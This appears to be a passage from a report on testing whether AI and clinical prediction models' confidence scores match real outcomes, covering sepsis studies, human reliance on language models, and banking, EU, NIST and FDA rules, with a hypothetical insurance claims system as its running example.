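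The sepsis model's ECE was 0.05. A model that gave every patient a score of zero would have had a lower ECE, 0.029, because only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis. Dutta and colleagues describe the calibration as relatively poor and warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Even at very high thresholds, no more than half of the patients above the threshold had sepsis. At a threshold of 9, which balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

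Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the same version in live use at four other health systems, over 227,091 visits. For each health system, they found the score threshold that would identify 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
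|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

All four sites had tuned the model to their own patients, yet the same score still meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 caught. Base rates do not explain the pattern, since Michigan's and Emory's were similar. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than infections that begin in hospital, and that hospital-onset infections were more common at Michigan and Oregon.

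Scores can also be too low in a new setting. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for primary care. Its developers also tested two versions of it on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, 37% of whom had sepsis. Both versions ranked the patients well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84, but there were 1.4 times as many sepsis cases as the first version predicted and 1.5 times as many as the second predicted.

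A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham is the most direct way to check whether calibration holds when conditions change. The insurer could run its system on incoming claims for a few months while handlers decide them as usual, then compare its scores with the results. Such a trial covers only the period in which it runs. Dutta and colleagues looked for deterioration from week to week and found none, but they measured ranking and precision, so they could have missed a gradual loss of calibration. A silent trial also cannot show what happens once people start to act on the scores.

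### Outcomes that mislead

Calibration compares scores with a recorded outcome, and someone has to choose that outcome. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same patients and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The ECE was 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 respectively. No set of scores could be calibrated to all three definitions, because the average score can match only one base rate.

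The definition of the outcome matters most when the recorded outcome is a stand-in for something else. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for their need for it. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients, so a calibration test against costs would have shown little miscalibration. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because less was spent on caring for black patients than for white patients with the same needs.

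Chouldechova raises the same worry about COMPAS, because its testers count arrests rather than crimes. According to FBI figures she cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. Scores of 0.20 for the first group and 0.10 for the second would be perfectly calibrated to arrests, but would make the first group look twice as dangerous.

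The insurer also uses a stand-in for correctness if it counts every undisputed decision as correct, because some customers with good grounds never complain. It can instead have senior staff decide a random sample of claims afresh and test the scores against their decisions, but this is slow and expensive, and the staff can be wrong too. For some outcomes, such as unsolved crimes, no better record than the stand-in exists.

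#### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan. The insurer would have a similar problem after launch, because handlers would no longer look at the top-scoring claims. Suppose the system decides another 500 claims and makes 70 errors, paying 50 claims that it should have refused and refusing 20 that it should have paid. Nobody complains about an undeserved payment, so if half of the wrongly refused customers dispute the decision, the insurer would learn of only 10 errors. It would conclude that 98% of the decisions were correct, when the true figure is 86%.

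In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as a case only if staff eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis would therefore count as not having sepsis, and a low score for that patient would count as correct.

A random audit would solve most of the insurer's problem. Handlers would examine a random sample of the claims that the system had already settled, whatever their scores. An audit of 100 claims would estimate the share settled correctly to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to tell 86% from 98% but not 94% from 96%. Random audits are harder for a lender, which would have to make some loans that it expects to lose money on.

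#### Outcomes that the prediction changes

Suppose the system gives 100 customers a dispute probability of 0.40, and a handler phones each of them to explain the decision. Only 10 then dispute it. The scores look 30 percentage points too high, although they may have been correct for what would have happened without the calls. If the insurer recalibrated the scores to 0.10, the handlers would stop calling these customers, and the disputes would return.

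A prediction can also cause the outcome it is scored against. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live and that the previous version was already producing alerts. Both points are reassuring about the number of cases, but they do not show that the same patients would have been labeled as having sepsis without the alerts.

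The insurer could separate the prediction from its effects by leaving a random tenth of the high-scoring customers without a call and testing calibration on them. This works only where withholding the action is acceptable. A hospital could not ignore a random tenth of its sepsis alerts, and the four health systems could not even run both versions silently, because their clinicians already relied on the alerts. A silent trial before launch avoids this problem, but its results become outdated as the insurer's customers and practices change.

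### What people do with the scores

Even if the scores are sound, people may never see them or may misjudge them. Many language-model products show only text, from which users have to guess how reliable an answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people guess. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The participants did not see the model's own confidence, taken from its token probabilities.

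One experiment used the models' usual explanations. In another, the explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and the researchers analysed the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence.

| Model | ECE: model | ECE: people, usual wording | ECE: people, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: people, usual wording | AUROC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
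| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the usual wording, people were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

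The gains from matched wording are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC 0.649, both still better than with the usual wording. The models are old, and the researchers picked an unusually large share of questions on which the models had low confidence, so the gap may not be the same size for a current product.

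Better judgements about the AI did not lead to better decisions. The participants who saw multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5's help and 45% with PaLM2's, while the models alone got 52% and 47%. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise the participants' scores. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues explain that participants could now tell when an answer was doubtful, but did not know enough about the subject to find a better one. Claims handlers know their subject, so they might gain more.

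People can also trust an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw its answers, far below what they could have expected from copying the AI, if it was as accurate on these tasks as in the past. Explanations made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence in their initial answer cut the odds that they would switch to the AI's by about 42%.

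The insurer can test this by giving handlers past claims with known answers, showing the scores to half of the handlers, and comparing the accuracy of the two groups and the system. If the handlers who see the scores do no better than the system alone, their checks add cost without preventing errors. But the test would show only how handlers behave in their first days with the system, when they know that someone is watching. Without the constant feedback that participants had in the experiment by Li and Steyvers, handlers may never learn to discount inflated scores, or may gradually start approving whatever the system proposes, and a short test could not detect either problem.

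## What the rules for reviews require

Regulators could require reviewers to test calibration, but few regulatory texts mention it. The clearest requirement is for European banks, which must compare actual defaults with those predicted by the models they use to calculate how much capital they need. For language models and agents, regulators mostly let the organisation choose the measure. Some of the detailed texts are only advisory, and some binding rules require accuracy only in general terms.

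### US banking guidance

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the guidance known to bankers as SR 26-2. It replaced guidance from 2011. In an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew the model-risk booklet of its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. SR 26-2 is therefore the main federal text on how banks should review their models.

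Under SR 26-2, validating a model includes outcomes analysis. For a model that estimates the probability of default, the obvious choice is a calibration test. But a bank could instead calculate only an AUROC, which uses the same outcomes. System C, with its inflated scores, would then look exactly as good as System B.

The guidance mentions "recalibration" twice, both times alongside adjustment and redevelopment as a possible response to a model that has deviated from expectations. A bank can hardly tell that a model needs recalibration without testing its calibration, so the guidance implies such a test. However, it specifies no metric, minimum sample or pass mark, and each bank sets its own performance thresholds. If those thresholds measure only how well the model ranks cases, inflated probabilities will not breach them.

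Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, in which case the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis for models that rely heavily on expert judgement, to find out how good the judgement was.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They could therefore still act against a bank with badly wrong default probabilities because of the danger it had created, but not because it omitted a particular test.

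Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, but the guidance still applies to other AI models. Suppose an American bank bought a system like the insurer's claims system to handle disputed card payments. SR 26-2 would cover a conventional model that predicted customer complaints but not the language model that wrote the recommendations, even though the language model's confidence scores are harder to obtain and interpret. The bank would have to decide on controls for the language model through its own risk management.

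The agencies planned to consult banks about the systems they had left out. In April the OCC announced that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would follow "in the near future". In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and the request does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. It would only gather views, so it would not impose a calibration test.

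The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners on 4 November that covers these systems. The title follows a recent executive order, and the framework itself (OCC, 2026) uses "super intelligence" for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, as well as their promise and potential. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic models because SR 26-2 already covers conventional ones. Its sixteen components include performance monitoring, testing and independent challenge.

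The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. An agent that follows simple rules but can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that metrics and thresholds may depend on the use, and that monitoring may address rare, harmful events as well as average performance. The possibility of monitoring for rare events is a good reason to report results for the highest-scoring outputs separately.

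But the framework creates no enforceable standards or supervisory expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. The summary also describes metrics, thresholds and human involvement as things a bank may calibrate to the use, meaning adjust to suit it. A search for the word "calibrated" can therefore mislead, because this sense of the word has nothing to do with whether confidence scores match outcomes.

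State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Examiners are not required to use this material.

### Default probabilities at European banks

In the European Union, a bank can get permission to calculate its capital requirements with its own models. One such model estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) over the next year. If the estimates are too low, the bank holds too little capital. Article 185 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which is binding law, therefore requires the bank to compare actual default rates with estimated PDs for each grade of borrower. If the actual rate is outside the expected range, the bank has to analyse why. This comparison is a calibration test,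 although the article doesn't use that term.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, does use the word "calibration". The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) set out common tests so that supervisors can compare models across banks. They treat "predictive ability (or calibration)" separately from "discriminatory power (or rank-ordering performance)", so a bank with a model like System C could not use the model's good ranking to hide its inflated scores.

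These instructions are not legally binding in themselves. Banks have to report the results because ECB decisions require it, so a bank should check which version of the tests its current decision refers to. Running the tests does not prove that a bank has met the law's requirements, and the bank remains responsible for choosing any further checks its models need.

#### The Jeffreys test

For each grade, the bank takes the estimated PD at the start of the year, the number of customers, *N*, and the number who default during the year, *D*. It then calculates

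*p* = *F*(PD; *D* + ½, *N* − *D* + ½)

Here *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which describes how likely different values of an unknown proportion are. The two ½ terms come from the Jeffreys prior, a conventional starting assumption that lets the data mostly determine the result. Under this prior, *p* is the probability that the true default rate is no higher than the bank's estimate. A small *p* suggests that the estimate is too low.

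Suppose the estimated PD is 1%. The table shows *p* for four possible results.

| Customers | Defaults | Observed default rate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.98 |

The second grade's observed default rate is further from the estimate than the first grade's, but it is weaker evidence against the estimate because the grade has fewer customers. The first grade had 16 defaults among 1,000 customers, which gives a beta distribution with a mean of about 1.6% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so a true rate of 1% or less is unlikely. The second grade had two defaults among 100 customers, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a true rate of 1% is quite plausible. One more default in the second grade would reduce *p* to 0.04, so the result for such a small grade can depend on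 a single borrower.

The ECB asks banks to report *p* but does not set a pass mark for it. If a bank used the common cut-off of 0.05, the first grade would fail and the second would pass. A grade might pass only because it is too small to reveal a problem, so a supervisor needs *N* and *D* as well as *p*. The bank has to report all three.

The test detects only estimates that are too low. In the last row, the bank expected ten defaults and had four, so its estimate was probably much too high, but the test gives a *p* of 0.98 and does not flag it. This makes sense for a supervisor who wants banks to hold enough capital. The insurer would need to test for errors in both directions, because scores that are too low send claims to handlers unnecessarily.

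The test uses the PD from the bank's capital calculation, after applying any regulatory minimum and adding a margin of conservatism. A bank could pass because of these adjustments even if the model's own estimates were too low. The PD also reflects any changes staff made to the model's rating. A good result therefore supports the bank's final figures, which are what the supervisor cares about, but is weaker evidence about the model alone.

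#### Grades, exclusions and related tests

Banks run the test on each grade and on the whole portfolio. Suppose a second grade has 1,000 customers, a PD of 3% and 24 defaults. Across this grade and the one that had 16 defaults, the bank expected 40 defaults and had 40, so the combined *p* is about 0.5. The separate tests show that the first grade's estimate was probably too low. The second grade's overestimate cancels this error in the total. However, testing many grades makes false alarms more likely.

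The formula assumes that customers default independently. A recession can affect many of them at once, so a *p* of 0.04 is weaker evidence than it looks. The ECB acknowledges that statistical tests have limits, especially in small samples, and says it will consider these limits when it interprets the results.

A bank could improve its result by leaving out awkward cases, so the instructions also specify who belongs in the sample. The bank must leave out customers whose ratings are more than 12 months old at the start of the year, or whose ratings rely on financial statements more than 24 months old. It also leaves out customers who have taken on a guarantor's rating and those it failed to rate properly. But it has to report the number in each category, so supervisors can see whether there were enough exclusions to matter. For customers with outdated or transferred ratings, it must also report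 the PD and the number of defaults.

To test ranking, the bank compares the model's current AUROC with the one it had when the bank first validated it. The test statistic is the fall in AUROC divided by the standard error of the current value. A model that ranked borrowers poorly from the start could therefore pass if it had not become much worse. The calibration test is stricter in this respect because it compares the PDs with actual defaults rather than with the model's past performance.

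The bank's validators also give each model an overall grade, which reflects how much its errors matter. They might report a major deficiency if the errors could change the bank's risk-weighted exposures, the figure it uses to calculate capital, by at least 5%, and a severe one if the change could be 10% or more. An ECE of 0.06 doesn't measure the consequences of a system's errors, but the insurer could estimate how much they would cost, as in the comparison of Systems A, B and C.

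#### The same test on insurance claims

The Jeffreys test works for the insurer's claims if errors replace defaults. A score of 0.95 implies 25 errors among 500 proposals, and the reviewers found 70, so *p* is less than one in a billion. At 0.75, they would expect 75 errors among 300 proposals and found 90, so *p* is about 0.025. At 0.55, they would expect 90 errors and found 90, so *p* is about 0.5.

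These results agree with the confidence intervals for the same groups. The test adds a simple figure that reviewers can calculate for every score in a spreadsheet. The figure does not show the size of the error, so reviewers would still need to report the observed rate.

#### The 2026 guide

The ECB also publishes a guide to how it interprets the law when banks ask to use internal models. In the June 2026 edition, it removed the material on estimating how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw, because the European Banking Authority is preparing guidelines on that subject, and listed no change to the chapter on default probabilities (ECB, 2026). The guide does not go beyond existing law, and banks can ignore the best practices in it if they comply in another way.

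The guide places calibration between development and validation in a model's life cycle. At this stage, developers adjust the level of the model's outputs, for example by matching the average probability of default (PD) to past default rates. A bank's documents may therefore call a model "calibrated" because developers completed this step, even if nobody later tested the result. A reviewer who sees "calibrated" should ask for a comparison of the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

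The guide also covers outcomes that depend on human judgement, such as whether a borrower is unlikely to pay. The ECB wants clear instructions for these decisions and regular checks for systematic differences in how people label similar cases. The insurer has the same problem when senior staff determine the correct decision on a past claim. If one of them is much stricter than another, the measured calibration will depend on who labelled which claims.

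### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but the duties that matter most here do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, which include AI used to assess people's creditworthiness and to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Settling household claims is not on the list, so these duties would probably not apply to the insurer's system even if the insurer operated in the EU.

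Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, help the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The technical documentation that the provider must prepare under Annex IV includes the test metrics and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for that system.

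Another provision, Article 9, requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. This should make it harder to choose a favorable metric after seeing the results, though the provider still decides which metrics to use.

These provisions do not mention calibration. A provider could take "accuracy" in its simplest sense and declare the same 90% accuracy for Systems A, B and C.

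The law arguably requires more when people act on the scores. Article 13 is meant to enable organisations to interpret a system's output properly, and an organisation cannot do that if it does not know that System C's scores are inflated. The provider would also struggle to explain under Annex IV why accuracy alone was an appropriate metric for a system whose scores determine which cases a person checks. The argument is weaker for a system whose scores only order a queue. Regulators and courts have not had to settle the matter because the duties are not yet in force.

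Technical standards may provide more detail. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229, part of which concerns accuracy and robustness and would be a natural place to explain when calibration belongs among the accuracy metrics. A draft does not create this presumption, and even a finished standard is voluntary, because a provider can show compliance in other ways.

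Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Reviewers in 2026 can prepare for the duties but cannot treat them as current obligations.

Some banks will eventually have to satisfy both sets of rules. The ECB notes that the AI Act could affect the models banks use to calculate capital, because banking law links those models to how banks assess creditworthiness in practice. Banking law would then require the bank to compare predicted and actual default rates, and the AI Act would require the provider to declare an accuracy metric for the same system. A calibration result could help meet both requirements, although only banking law clearly requires one.

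### Medical guidelines and the NIST framework

TRIPOD+AI, a guideline that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, lists what a study of a clinical prediction model should report. Authors should say how they evaluated the model, and the guideline gives discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples. They should also describe any recalibration, whether for all patients or for particular groups or settings, and give confidence intervals for performance estimates, including those for important subgroups.

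This specifies nearly everything a reader needs to judge a model's probabilities. But TRIPOD+AI covers how researchers report a study and sets no standard for the model itself, so a paper could report very poor calibration and still comply. The guideline has no legal force of its own, though some journals ask authors to submit the checklist with their paper. It applies to models that predict a diagnosis or a future health outcome. A separate extension, TRIPOD-LLM, covers research on language models.

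In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers supply detailed evidence of performance, including results for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device once it is on sale. The FDA labels these recommendations non-binding, and they do not prescribe a single calibration metric for every device.

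Such a rule would be difficult to write because the same guidance has to cover software that outlines a tumour on a scan and software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and only the sepsis software necessarily produces a probability. The FDA influences manufacturers mainly through its decision on each device, so even a non-binding document can matter a great deal to a company that needs permission to sell its product. For example, if doctors are supposed to act when a predicted risk exceeds 10%, the agency's reviewers can ask the manufacturer to show how often patients with that predicted risk have the condition.

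The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use in any industry. Many organisations outside the United States borrow from it. Organisations following its "Measure" function should test systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. They should show that each system is valid and reliable under conditions similar to those of its intended use, and document how far the results generalise.

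If a system's output is a probability, an organisation probably cannot show that it is valid without testing calibration. However, the framework does not set a calibration metric, and an organisation could easily report accuracy and error rates instead. The framework also calls for measures of uncertainty in performance assessments, which could cause confusion. A 95% confidence interval around a system's accuracy is such a measure, but it describes the uncertainty of the test result and does not show whether the system's own confidence scores are right.

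NIST's accompanying playbook suggests actions for each part of the framework, and organisations can choose which ones to take. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it follows the framework without having tested calibration. A buyer should ask a vendor that says this what it measured.

### Frontier developers and state laws

Companies that develop the most capable AI models also review them before release, but their frameworks for doing so centre on severe harm. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI examines whether a model could give people serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework address similar dangers. A model that poses little danger of this kind can still be badly overconfident about insurance claims. A developer may also publish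 results on factual errors or calibration, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 report.

State laws have made parts of this process compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on a new model when they release it. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, which the law counts as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks when it takes effect in January 2027. Neither law makes a calibration test a condition of release.

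The insurer therefore can't judge a vendor's confidence scores by its compliance with these laws. The vendor may have built its claims product on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and added its own scoring method, which the model's developer has never seen.

The table below compares the main texts. "Implied" means that the text does not explicitly require calibration testing, but an organisation could hardly comply without it.

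| Text | Applies to | Treatment of calibration | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, Federal Reserve and others, 2026 | Conventional models at US banks; excludes generative and agentic AI | Implied by outcomes analysis; mentions recalibration but sets no metric | No |
| Examiner framework, OCC, 2026 | Mainly generative and agentic AI at US banks | Choice of metrics depends on the use | No |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 185 | EU banks' own credit risk models | Requires a comparison of estimated and actual default rates | Yes |
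| Validation reporting instructions, ECB, 2019 | Credit risk models at the largest euro-area banks | Named; prescribes the Jeffreys test for PDs | Not themselves, but ECB decisions require the reporting |
| Guide to internal models, ECB, June 2026 | Banks' own models for calculating capital | Named as a step in a model's life cycle | No, but it interprets binding law |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 and Annex IV | High-risk AI systems | Not named; arguably implied where people act on confidence scores | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
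| prEN 18229 | High-risk AI systems | Draft detail on accuracy and robustness | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and playbook | Any organisation | Implied for systems that produce probabilities; no set metric | No |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | AI-enabled medical devices | No single metric for all devices | No, but the FDA can ask for evidence on a particular device |
| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | Studies of clinical prediction models | Named as an example of what to report | No, though some journals ask for the checklist |
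| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No calibration test required | Yes; New York's from January 2027 |

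## Why calibration is often missing from reviews

Most rules let the organisation choose the measure, so the insurer's reviewers could approve a claims system without ever comparing its scores with outcomes. It is hard to establish how often real reviewers do this because companies seldom publish their internal reviews. The evidence comes mainly from published reports on new language models and published studies of medical prediction models, and both often omit calibration.

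### Reports on new language models

In work published in September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The developers gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the check an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The sample is also small, and OpenAI and Google each account for two of the nine reports. But a longer check in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* had the same result. It lists 29 reports and model cards that ten developers published after the GPT-4 report, and none includes a calibration metric. Five of the nine reports are not on the longer list, so the two checks together cover 34 documents.

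Neither check covers the newest models, so practice may have changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is not on either list and comes close to being an exception. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 factual questions and counted each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The share correct minus the share incorrect was 0.57. Unlike plain accuracy, this net score rewards a model for abstaining when it would probably be wrong. But it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. A model that answered every question and got 78.5% right would score 0.57, and so would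 one that got 67% right, got 10% wrong and abstained on the rest, whatever confidence either one stated. No other test in the card's section on honesty measures calibration either.

As in the banking documents, "calibration" can mean something else here. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved in the "timing and calibration" of its engagement with potentially harmful requests.

Outside evaluators sometimes publish calibration results when a model's developer does not. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* points to HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, both of which have included calibration results. A buyer may therefore find a figure for such a model, but it will measure calibration on exam questions rather than insurance claims.

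### Studies of medical prediction models

Medical researchers have counted such omissions more carefully. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of AI models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery, found that 9 of 45 studies (20%) explicitly analyzed calibration and another three gave some information about it. *Models Predicting Postpartum Glucose Intolerance Among Women* found 13 studies that reported an AUROC but cited only three for calibration. An older review, *Use of machine learning to analyse routinely collected intensive care unit data*, found that researchers focused on discrimination and few reported calibration.

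Calibration is not always missing. *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults* covers 24 studies of people with diabetes, and 20 of them reported calibration. Of those 20, 18 included a calibration plot and two gave only the *P* value of a Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

The type of model explains at most part of the difference. Researchers with a background in conventional statistics may be more used to checking calibration, and 22 of the 32 frailty models were logistic regressions, but most of the glucose models were conventional too. All of these reviews cover narrow subjects, so averaging their figures would not give a rate for medicine in general.

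A reported calibration result can also be weak evidence. Nineteen of the frailty studies tested their models only on data from the same source as the development data. An ordinary logistic regression's average prediction equals the base rate in the data used to fit it, so a calibration plot of that data will make the model look better calibrated than it is. Only 15 of the 45 sepsis studies tested the main model on later patients or patients from another hospital, or had independent investigators test it. In such tests, one model's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.60.

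### From published reports to internal reviews

Published documents are only indirect evidence about internal reviews. A developer may test calibration and keep the result private, particularly if it is poor. Large euro-area banks, for example, send their tests of default probabilities to the ECB, and a survey of public documents would miss them. A published calibration plot also does not prove that anyone on an approval committee looked at it.

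The published omissions show that experts often leave out the calibration test even when they have everything they need to run it. It is plausible that busy review teams do the same, but the omissions give no estimate of how many do. They also help us judge the proposed explanations, because some cannot apply to people who already had the scores and outcomes.

### Rules that do not name calibration

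One explanation is that reviewers test what the rules mention, and few rules mention calibration. European banks fit this pattern, since the law requires them to compare predicted and actual defaults. But they also have long records of defaults and a supervisor worried about their capital, so it is unclear how much of their behaviour is due to the rule.

The lack of an explicit requirement may not fully explain why reviews omit calibration. The EU AI Act and the NIST framework don't name AUROC either, yet the frailty researchers reported discrimination, which AUROC measures, for every model. People evidently run tests that no rule requires if their profession expects them. Naming a test in a guideline may also not be enough to get it reported. Only a fifth of the sepsis studies explicitly analyzed calibration, although TRIPOD+AI lists it among the things a medical study should report. Some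 of those studies may be older than the guideline.

The wording of a rule can also lead reviewers to the wrong test. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that "accuracy" in the AI Act does not mean the percentage of correct outputs. When the European Commission asked for technical standards, it defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A reviewer who reads "appropriate level of accuracy" and writes down "90%" has therefore measured something narrower than the Act requires. The duties do not apply yet, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to focus on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers, and they worry that companies will then settle for superficial tests.

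That the rules' silence on calibration causes reviewers to leave it out is a reasonable guess, and probably a partial explanation at best.

### Accuracy and AUROC as substitutes

Reviewers may believe that good accuracy or AUROC already covers calibration. In the medical reviews, researchers reported discrimination far more often than calibration, but the reviews do not show whether they held this belief. Some may have understood the difference but lacked space, or omitted a calibration plot because they disliked the result.

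There is some evidence of real confusion about calibration. Stevens and Poppe found that most papers that used the calibration slope misread it as a measure of calibration. Even Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, specialists in the subject, use "calibration" for what is strictly discrimination. If experts confuse these ideas, a risk committee could easily do the same. A simple experiment would settle the matter better than more counting. It would give reviewers the accuracy and AUROC of System B and System C and ask whether the insurer can safely use the same decision threshold for both. Reviewers who say yes have mistaken ranking for calibration.

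### Missing scores, outcomes and access

Reviews may also omit calibration because the reviewer lacks one of three things, the first of which is a confidence score. Many language-model products show only text, so a reviewer may assume that there is nothing to calibrate.

The wording of a model's answer is a poor substitute for a confidence score. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often language models expressed doubt or otherwise hedged without being asked. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. About 44% of answers were wrong, so a reviewer who checked only the hedged answers among 1,000 would read about 170 and find about 110 of the 440 errors, compared with about 75 if they checked 170 at random.

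The models did little better when a question left out something essential, such as which person or place it was about. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. They said what they had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 27 of 471 such answers. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a system that decides a claim as though the file gave a date for the leak when it doesn't.

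Reviewers can often get a confidence score from a product that doesn't show one. If the product accepts instructions, they can ask the model to state its confidence. If it accepts repeated inputs, they can run the same case several times and see how often its answers agree. Reviewers can't ask for a confidence score when a product accepts only a claim form and returns "pay" or "decline", but they can still submit the same form repeatedly, unless the vendor has fixed the system to give the same answer every time.

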